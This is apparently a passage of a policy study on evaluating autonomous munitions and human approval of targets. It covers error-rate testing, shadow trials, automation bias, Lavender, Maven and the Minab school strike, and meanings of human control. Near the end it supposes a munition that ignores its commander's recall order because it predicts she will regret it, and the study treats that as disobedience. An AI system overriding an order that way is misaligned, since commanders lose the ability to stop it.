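The unit used for an error rate matters too, because small error rates add up over many decisions. If a munition examines 500 vehicles on a flight, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error on each, it has about a 39 per cent chance of wrongly selecting at least one. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead to a lethal attack with no person in between to catch the error.

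Testing a munition's agreement with commanders usually takes fewer cases than testing for wrongful attacks, because disagreement is more common. If the munition's decisions match a panel's in 90 of 100 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is roughly 84 to 96 per cent. With 360 matches in 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 87 to 93 per cent. Even a test of 400 cases can miss a rare and disastrous disagreement.

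### When the figures stop applying

The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the force will use the weapon. Trials on test ranges are often not independent. If testers fly ten runs in an afternoon over the same ground with the same vehicles, the tenth provides little new information. A common approximation of the number of independent trials is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *r* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 300 runs in groups of ten and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the testers have the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. These support only the claim that the error rate is below 5.5 per cent.

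The second assumption fails when the munition moves to new terrain. Suppose that a share *u* of the situations in a campaign is of a kind that the trials never included, such as vehicles half buried in rubble. In the worst case the munition gets all of those wrong, so the highest error rate compatible with the trials is about

*u* + (1 − *u*) × 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean trials and *u* at 5 per cent, this comes to about 5.1 per cent. Running 30,000 trials of the same kind would lower it only to 5.0 per cent, so the testers would do better to spend the money on a few hundred trials in rubble.

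An enemy makes this worse by looking for the weapon's mistakes and causing more of them. If launcher crews learn that the munition attacks any long vehicle with tubes on top, they can fasten drainpipes to farm lorries and let it attack those. An error too rare to appear in 3,000 trials could then happen every day. Testers can prepare for some of this by paying a team to try to fool the munition. The team's success rate shows how easily an enemy could fool it, but not how often the munition will fail, because the team picks hard cases.

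A software update in effect creates a new, untested weapon, even if engineers changed only a few lines. Running the new version on recordings from earlier trials is inexpensive and can quickly reveal unwanted changes. But if the engineers used those recordings to develop the update, a clean result is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere, because they may have fitted it to those recordings. The recordings also can't show what the munition's camera would have filmed if the new version had turned left where the old one turned right.

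### Recording the machine's choices while people decide

A force can also test the munition's decisions in a real campaign without letting it attack anything, which engineers call running a system in shadow mode. A drone carries the munition's camera and software over the town, with no connection to a warhead. The software records each vehicle it would have attacked, while the staff decide on strikes in the usual way.

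In an invented trial, the staff and the software both assess 2,000 vehicles over three months:

| | Software would attack | Software would hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff attack** | 36 | 4 |
| **Staff hold fire** | 10 | 1,950 |

The software and the staff agree on 1,986 vehicles, or 99.3 per cent, but most of those were ordinary cars that neither would attack. The software would have made 46 attacks, and the staff refused ten of them, more than a fifth. Those ten deserve most of the evaluator's time. Suppose the software mistook six cranes for launchers, chose three launchers next to occupied houses, and correctly identified one launcher that the staff had missed. The first six are recognition errors, and the next three show that the software ignores something the staff consider. The last case counts in the software's favour.

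Several precautions make such a trial more informative. The staff shouldn't see the software's choices before recording their own, because people often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Engineers shouldn't update the software during the trial. Somebody also has to find out what the disputed vehicles were, which takes planning because nobody normally inspects a vehicle that the force decided not to attack. A second drone could film each disputed vehicle from another angle while it is still there.

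The method has limits. A munition would choose its own route, so it might meet different vehicles than the piloted drone does. The enemy has no reason yet to adapt to a weapon that has never attacked. The staff may also refuse a strike because of a fact that the software never received, such as a ceasefire due at noon. The evaluator should record the reason for each disagreement so that missing information isn't mistaken for a fault in the software.

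A shadow trial gives the weapon thousands of chances to make mistakes in real weather and traffic without putting people on the ground at risk from the munition. The directive doesn't require such a trial, but one would fit naturally between testing and the second senior review, or before a commander uses an approved weapon in a new place.

### When to reopen an approval

The directive requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for instance because it has learned from new data. An approval can also go out of date while the software stays the same. If a new order lowers the casualty threshold from five to two, the old safeguards may no longer be enough for a munition that can't count people.

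| What has changed | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software or sensor | All earlier error rates | Recorded cases, then new trials |
| Rules of engagement | Which attacks the munition should refuse | The translation of each changed clause, and scenario tests of it |
| Theatre | How common launchers are, and what they might be confused with | Recognition trials with local vehicles, then a shadow trial |
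| Enemy tactics | Error rates from before the enemy adapted | Trials with the new decoys or hiding places |

A wrongful attack or a near miss should also reopen the approval, without waiting for a statistical pattern. Suppose the force expects one attack in 1,000 to be wrongful. Even if it is right, there is a 9 per cent chance of two or more wrongful attacks in 500. Three or more would be strong evidence that the rate is higher than expected, because the chance of that would otherwise be only about 1.4 per cent, but waiting for that evidence means allowing a third wrongful attack. It makes more sense to suspend attacks of that kind after the first, find the cause and test for it.

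An investigation needs good records. Stumborg and colleagues recommend two kinds of log. The first covers the weapon's development, including where its data, software and hardware came from. The second covers its use, including its inputs, actions and results. For the munition, the second log should contain at least:

- the exact version of the software, and the orders loaded into it
- who approved the launch, when, and for what area
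- what the sensors received, what the software identified and how confident it was
- any messages to or from the operator
- what observers found afterwards.

The log should include the occasions when the munition evaluated a vehicle but did not attack, because nobody can calculate an error rate from attacks alone. Investigators can also use the sensor data and the same software to replay a decision and test it for reason agreement.

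A munition that explodes destroys any log on board. It can transmit the log before it dives, but jamming may prevent this, and without a radio link nobody watches the attack either. A force could send a second drone to film such attacks, or accept that it will have no record of some of them and limit the munition to places where a missing record matters less.

### American oversight in late 2026

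The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would make some of these practices law. According to the Arms Control Association, a covered weapon would have to keep records of its "target selection data and logic", give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and let them intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon's independent test office would check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill also lists prohibited uses, including letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

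Much of the text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Its stated purposes include "maximizing autonomy" as well as setting rules for review, so its sponsors aren't trying to keep these weapons out of service. The rules may apply earlier in development than the directive does. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, requirements for testing and human oversight would apply before prototyping, which the directive doesn't cover.

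These provisions are not yet law. The House committee's version, approved in June, told the Pentagon to update the directive but left more of the specifics to it. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and was still a bill. It includes sections on alternative ways to test weapons, test corridors for small drones, regional test hubs, and a central repository of test facilities, which the House Armed Services Committee had proposed to help the services test weapons more efficiently.

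On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, so an evaluator has to check which version governs a particular weapon. A new version could change the senior review, the exemptions or the tests.

On 1 July the Pentagon put all its unmanned and autonomous systems under one portfolio manager, who reports to the deputy secretary. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the aim as faster development, purchasing and fielding. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, reports that the new office took over powers from the army, navy and other services. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary is also the official who can waive the senior review. The same person may therefore be responsible for fielding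 weapons quickly and for deciding whether a weapon can skip that review.

On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. Congress must approve a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

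The Senate Armed Services Committee supports a similar body, and its bill would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. According to PolicyRisk, the head of that command would be the main authority for testing such systems in operational conditions. This could make the tests more like real missions, but it would also let an organisation with a strong interest in using the weapons judge whether they were ready. That makes the independent test office's role more important.

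### Whether the existing rules are enough

Horowitz argues that every American weapon already has to pass legal and technical reviews, and that the directive on autonomous weapons mostly restates those requirements. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review, and a commander remains responsible for each use of force. He points out that the navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He thinks the greater danger is that officials imagine prohibitions that don't exist and delay weapons the military would need when jamming cuts its radio links.

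His case is strongest for ships and aircraft. He says that autonomous weapons are easier to envisage on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that a tank would be among the hardest to build and test because it could meet so many different situations. A munition over a town has much the same problem. The Phalanx's record is reassuring about guns that shoot at incoming missiles, but it is poor evidence of how well a weapon could tell a launcher from a crane outside an apartment block.

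Horowitz also wrote in May 2025, before the changes of 2026. His argument depends on the Pentagon testing thoroughly, and critics now have reasons to doubt that it will. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the independent test office's funding by two-thirds. In November, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon statement that more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems had been delivered that year to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. The same month, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to respond by putting robust safeguards into the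 defence bill.

This evidence shows that the Pentagon is fielding weapons faster and has proposed to spend less on independent testing, but not that any particular weapon went into service untested. The 25,000 systems may include many that a person flies by remote control, and Congress can reject the budget cut. Slow approval also endangers lives. If an enemy has learned to fool the munition with drainpipes, a force made to wait a year for corrected software would spend that year either attacking farm lorries or going without the weapon.

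Frequent software updates can outpace testing. If engineers release new software every month and the force wants to claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent for each release, testers need 3,000 error-free trials a month, or about 100 a day. Computers can easily replay that many recorded cases, but few test ranges could fly that many. A force that updates this quickly will have to rely mainly on recordings and simulations, use its live flights to test whatever the update changed, and make a weaker claim about the error rate until it has enough trials to support the 0.1 per cent figure.

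## Checking whether human approval catches errors

When a force can't run enough trials to show that a munition picks the right targets, it can ask a person to approve each target. A mismatch between the munition's choices and a commander's would matter much less if an officer stopped every attack that the commander would have refused, but the officer has to notice the mistakes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. An evaluator can check whether approval catches errors by testing the munition and its approver together and counting the errors that get past both.

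### What an approver needs

Suppose the munition circling the town photographs a long mobile crane near the apartment block and mistakenly labels it a launcher. The picture appears on an officer's screen, with buttons to approve or refuse the attack.

The officer needs enough time, and how much depends on the question. She can see within seconds whether a bus is in the street, but finding out who is at home in the apartment block may take a quarter of an hour. If she receives 60 pictures an hour, she has only a minute for each.

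She also needs information that the software didn't use. If she has only the photograph that the classifier got wrong, she may misidentify the crane too. A second drone could show it from the other side, or an analyst might know that builders are repairing the block.

The person approving targets must be free to refuse on a suspicion, without first proving the software wrong. If her superiors question every refusal and no approvals, she will learn to approve. She also has to know which of her actions counts as approval. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody had to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The director either didn't know this would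 happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment, according to an account quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Even with all this, the officer may not notice the crane. If the last 200 vehicles on her screen were launchers, she will probably expect the next one to be a launcher too.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, such as approving the attack on the crane, and errors of omission, such as not looking for residents because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when an officer refuses to attack a real launcher because she distrusts the classifier.

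Suppose the munition flags 29 vehicles, of which 19 are launchers and 10 are not, as in the earlier calculation. The table gives invented results for three officers who each review all 29.

| Officer | Launchers attacked, out of 19 | Other vehicles attacked, out of 10 | Share of attacks on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 17 | 2 | 11% |
| Trusts the software | 19 | 9 | 32% |
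| Distrusts the software | 9 | 1 | 10% |

The careful officer and the distrustful one have almost the same share of wrong attacks, but the distrustful officer leaves ten launchers free to fire at the airfield. You couldn't tell from the approval rate which officers check carefully either, because a careful officer would approve everything if the software flagged only launchers.

Making targeting software more accurate can lead officers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. For example, if an early version mislabels 300 of 1,000 targets and officers catch 80 per cent of the errors, 60 wrong attacks go ahead. If a later version mislabels only 10, but officers have grown used to its being right and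 catch 20 per cent, eight go ahead. The force is much better off with the later version, but an evaluator who assumed that officers still caught 80 per cent would expect two wrong attacks instead of eight.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, responded to good and bad advice. The cadets used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In one of the nine conditions, they received no advice.

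The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

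| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are apparently shares of all easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. The AI was right in about half of those, so there was no bad advice to follow. The last row covers only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets still did better than the public, but the share of bad advice they followed was about double the 3.9 per cent.

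The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent of their practice identifications right. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it, because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They had predicted less algorithm aversion among cadets than among the public and found no significant difference, but this measure makes the result weak evidence either way.

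Counting switches also leaves out errors that the person and the software share. In a hypothetical example, software mislabels 100 aircraft. An officer initially makes the same mistake on 20 of them, so she agrees with the software. She identifies the other 80 correctly at first, but changes eight of those answers to match the software's. Automation bias accounts for those eight errors, but the figure that matters for a weapon is the 28 wrong identifications left after her review.

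Some features of the experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer approving a munition's target would usually see the software's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and no force would knowingly field software that inaccurate. On the other hand, an experienced analyst with several minutes might do much better than a cadet with seven seconds.

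The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, though Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' greater reliance on it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside a laboratory, it does make sense to rely more on a tested system, but an officer who hears that a munition passed 3,000 trials may likewise check its choices less carefully, even over terrain that the trials never covered.

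The experiment doesn't establish that military training caused the cadets' advantage. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public sample, and took part three years later, when far more people had used AI tools. Samotin also works at West Point, so replication by researchers elsewhere would be useful.

Cadets are not yet officers, and experiments with serving personnel are scarce. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite earlier studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on military attitudes to AI, including an experiment on trust in the US military. Those studies found that some military groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how to use and oversee it. An officer may sincerely hold such views and still approve the sixtieth image in an hour without checking it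 properly. The US Air Force's DASH experiments involved serving staff, but their published results compare people's plans with the software's, so they don't show how often staff catch the software's mistakes.

### Crews with seconds to decide

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

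The US Navy's inquiry described a smaller role for the Aegis system. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Aegis's information therefore pointed to an airliner, but the crew may have misread or misreported the data rather than distrusted the system. Training people to trust a reliable system might help with distrust, whereas misreading calls for clearer displays and a second person to check the first one's reports.

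The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong classification. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Teaching crews to be more sceptical of their systems might have saved the Tornado, but it could also have made a crew like the one on the *Vincennes* more likely to ignore correct information. Crews need to learn when their particular system tends to be wrong, which general advice about trusting machines doesn't cover.

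### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that the army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

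If that account is right, giving officers more time would have achieved little by itself. About 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong. If 95 of those belonged to men, checking each target's sex could remove at most five errors, however carefully the officer did it, because the check doesn't establish whether a man is a militant.

The Israeli army disputed the report. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Based on a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

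These explanations suggest different remedies. If officers approved names after a glance, the army could give them more time and better information. If commanders had decided that a fairly low confidence score was enough, a diligent officer might examine a file and approve it because it met that standard. Commanders would then have to raise the standard to reduce errors. One explanation could be true of some units or months of the war, and the other of others. Records of how long officers kept each file open, and how many names they removed, would settle much of the dispute.

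### What Maven speeds up

The American company Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that combines drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

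Before the war, an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. If each staff worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, 2,000 people would have 24 hours of staff time per target, and 20 would have about 14 minutes. Much of the work that Maven saves is searching and copying, so the loss of scrutiny may be far smaller than the loss of staff time. But people who copy coordinates from one system to another sometimes notice that something is odd, and a smaller staff has fewer chances to do so.

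Approvers may also have to judge something the software never assessed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near his compound that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander misjudged who was in it. The commander had to make that judgement during a raid, while most of the surveillance was trained on the compound.

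Older figures suggest that early Maven needed close checking. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the version used in Iran.

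### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Crootof dates the strike to March, but the later reports agree on February.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security reports that munitions experts judged the fragments in images to be consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and that investigators located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

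The cause is less certain, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. In March, officials described preliminary findings to journalists. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* added that investigators still didn't know why nobody had double-checked the data.

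Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, an official told reporters, but wanted to examine the failures further. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The Pentagon still had no release date in late October, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

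Unnamed sources have made more specific allegations:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them, but the note went unseen and the relevant systems didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and people ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, as related in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
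- Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. EconoTimes attributes these claims to Bloomberg's sources in the internal review.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict the allegations about staff, because Maven could have worked as designed and passed on a label that was years out of date to people who trusted it too much. Earlier sources, including Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that chatbots such as Claude, which Maven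 included at the time, apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't explain why the decision was wrong. Checking the site against the same outdated database wouldn't have revealed the error, but recent images or the analyst's note could have contradicted the label. If the sources are right about the warnings, the approvers also had a reason to look further.

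Ignoring such a prompt may be automation bias, but staff in a hurry might have skipped the same check on a list compiled by hand. Crootof compares Minab with two earlier American errors in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Armed forces can clearly attack the wrong people without Maven. Maven may have contributed to the error at Minab by speeding up the process, if somebody would have used the hours it saved to check the site.

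The investigators' records could help show which explanation is right. An evaluator would want to know whether the warning appeared on the approver's screen, how long the file was open, and how many other recommended sites the staff removed that day. If they removed a dozen for having outdated entries, Minab was a lapse in a check that usually worked, but if they removed none from a list with many such entries, they were hardly checking.

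### A legal minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must respond immediately, presumably including guns that shoot at incoming missiles, would be exempt.

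The group bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It says operators also need training, good displays and a command culture that encourages them to question the software.

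Five seconds could be enough for some decisions. An officer already watching the street beside the launcher could see a school bus arrive and press a button to stop the attack. A fixed minimum is also easy for an inspector to check, and it would prevent a manufacturer from claiming human approval for a design that allows only one second to decide.

The group's proposed minimum of five seconds is far too short for most of the other questions in a strike. Drivers in the study had to work out where other cars were, which is much easier than finding out whether a building marked as a naval facility has become a school. The group itself says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, an operator can't properly process and override a recommendation, so the distinction between manual and automatic modes loses its meaning.

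The exemptions also remove many of the cases in which the rule would matter. The group's main historical evidence comes from the Patriot, an air-defence system that would probably be exempt as a time-critical defence. If jamming cuts a munition's radio link, nobody can use the five seconds, so a commander would need a waiver for the missions in which autonomy is most useful. Notifying Congress would at least reveal whether waivers had become routine.

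The rule would need to specify whether its minimum time applies to how long each munition waits or to how long the officer spends on each decision. If ten munitions find targets at the same moment and one officer supervises them all, each munition can wait five seconds while the officer has an average of half a second per decision. Setting a minimum time per decision for each officer would fix this, but the munitions would then have to queue.

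The proposal wouldn't have covered Minab, because officers chose the coordinates and a cruise missile flew to them. Five more seconds before launch wouldn't have helped without new information. The group's other recommendation is that the Pentagon, before awarding a contract, require evidence of a system's reliability and a document listing its training data, known failures and suitable uses. This might do more to prevent such errors, although it too is aimed at the software. An approver who knew from that document that Maven didn't check the age of a database entry would have a reason to check the age herself.

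### Planting errors for approvers to find

A force can test how well its approving officers catch errors by planting some in exercises. The evaluator adds targets known to be wrong, such as a crane labelled as a launcher or a school with an outdated database entry, and records how many the officers refuse. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of bags. Exercises are safer for this than real operations, where the software would have to block any attack on a planted target and people could die if the block failed.

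The exercise should count each kind of error separately. If officers refuse 40 of 50 planted false targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their overall catch rate is roughly 69 to 91 per cent. But they might have refused all 25 cranes, which they could see in the pictures, and only 15 of the 25 buildings with outdated entries. The exercise should also include real launchers seen from odd angles or partly hidden, to measure how often officers reject correct recommendations.

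The officers should work at the speed and volume of a real campaign, and planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. The test must therefore be long. With one error in every 100 targets, an evaluator needs 5,000 reviews to include 50 errors. Planting more errors shortens the test, but officers who meet a mistake every few minutes will stay more alert than they would in a campaign. One compromise is to run a short test with frequent errors first. If officers miss many errors even then, the longer test is unnecessary.

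The evaluator can also compare three groups of staff. The first sees the software's label at once, the second records its own identification before seeing the label, as the West Point cadets did, and the third works without the software. If the second group catches many more errors than the first, the force can adopt its procedure without changing the munition. If the third group makes fewer wrong attacks than either of the others, the software is making the staff's decisions worse despite the approval step.

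## Judging whether a close match counts as human control

Suppose the best possible evidence shows that the launcher-hunting munition decides every case as its commander would if she had the same information. That would not settle whether she controls it, because control depends on what she can make the munition do, not on how closely its decisions match hers.

Matching a commander's targeting decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon to be under her control. If an allied officer sends a munition identical to hers over the same town under the same limits, it may attack exactly the launchers she would have attacked. She still doesn't control it, because she can't give it orders or call it back. A pilot who carries out her order to strike despite thinking it unwise is under her control, even though the pilot would have decided differently.

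### When the commander changes her mind

A commander who says that she controls the munition could mean any of three things:

- Prediction: it does what I would do.
- Direction: it does so because I ordered it.
- Intervention: I can stop it.

The difference appears when her decision changes after launch. Suppose she approves launching the munition at 05:30, and at 07:40 it finds a loaded launcher beside the apartment block, where an attack would probably kill three residents. One of three things has happened between those times.

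| What changes after launch | Munition without a radio link | Munition with a working link |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus stops beside the launcher | Holds fire, because it recognises the bus | Holds fire, because it recognises the bus |
| The last aircraft leaves the airfield | Attacks, because it can't see the airfield | Holds fire if somebody sends the news or a recall order |
| The commander decides that three deaths are too many | Attacks, because none of its facts has changed | Holds fire if it obeys her recall order |

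In the bus case, a good match is all she needs. In the aircraft case, the munition applies the same weights to the facts as she would, but it lacks one of the facts. Her change of mind about the three deaths is the hardest case, because nothing about the target is different. She may have just read the assessment of yesterday's strike, but the munition still applies the weight she gave to civilian deaths when engineers measured her decisions.

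Engineers might try to make the software predict the commander's changes of mind as well. If they succeed, the munition might hold fire at 07:40, before she has told anyone to stop it. She would get the result she wanted, but not because she ordered it. To test whether she directs the munition, an evaluator needs a case where her order and the prediction conflict. Suppose she sends a recall order and the software correctly predicts that she will regret it by the evening. A munition that attacked anyway would be disobeying her, even though the attack would match her considered judgment better than her order did.

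Ordinary comparisons of decisions can't reveal this fault, since the officers' answers go to the evaluator and not to the munition. The evaluator needs separate trials in which an officer orders the munition to break off an attack that its software would otherwise continue. An order to hold fire should always override the software, but an order to attack should do so only within the law and the rules of engagement.

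To intervene, an officer needs a link to the munition, enough time and a reason to act. She can also have the ability to intervene without the other two elements of control. With an abort button, she could stop a munition that picked vehicles at random, but she wouldn't have chosen any of its targets. If jamming is likely, designers can make permission expire, so that the munition attacks only if it has received a signal from headquarters in the past ten minutes. Without a link, it would then hold fire in all three rows of the table. However, an enemy with a jammer could then prevent every munition over the town from attacking.

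A close match still helps a commander control a weapon. To direct it sensibly, she must be able to foresee how it will act on her orders, and she will rarely need to stop a weapon that decides as she would. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that an officer who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully, so a close match can also make her less able to intervene in practice.

### The American standard

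Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause refers to judgment rather than control, and it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. Horowitz interprets it as allowing a commander and an operator to meet the requirement before they launch a missile that nobody can call off. A munition whose targeting decisions closely match a human commander's could therefore meet the American standard even without a radio link.

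The match alone would not meet this requirement. If the commander launched the munition only because its software decides as she does, she would have judged only the software. She would still have to consider the attack itself, on this town, at this hour, with these residents at home. The directive also requires systems to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" (quoted in Deveraux 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College). A network that reproduced her decisions might fail that second requirement if no one could explain how it did so.

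### The wording from the UN expert group

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states add separate protocols on particular weapons. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting.

The report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that whether a system fits this wording depends on what a combination of weapons and components can do. If a computer at headquarters ran the model of the commander's judgment and sent its output to the munition, that computer might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review too.

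Whether the report covers the weapon does not depend on how well the weapon decides. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, the chair recorded an understanding that makes much the same distinction as the American definition, between a particular formation and a class of targets. The munition chooses among launchers of one model, so the text covers it even if its choices match its commander's perfectly.

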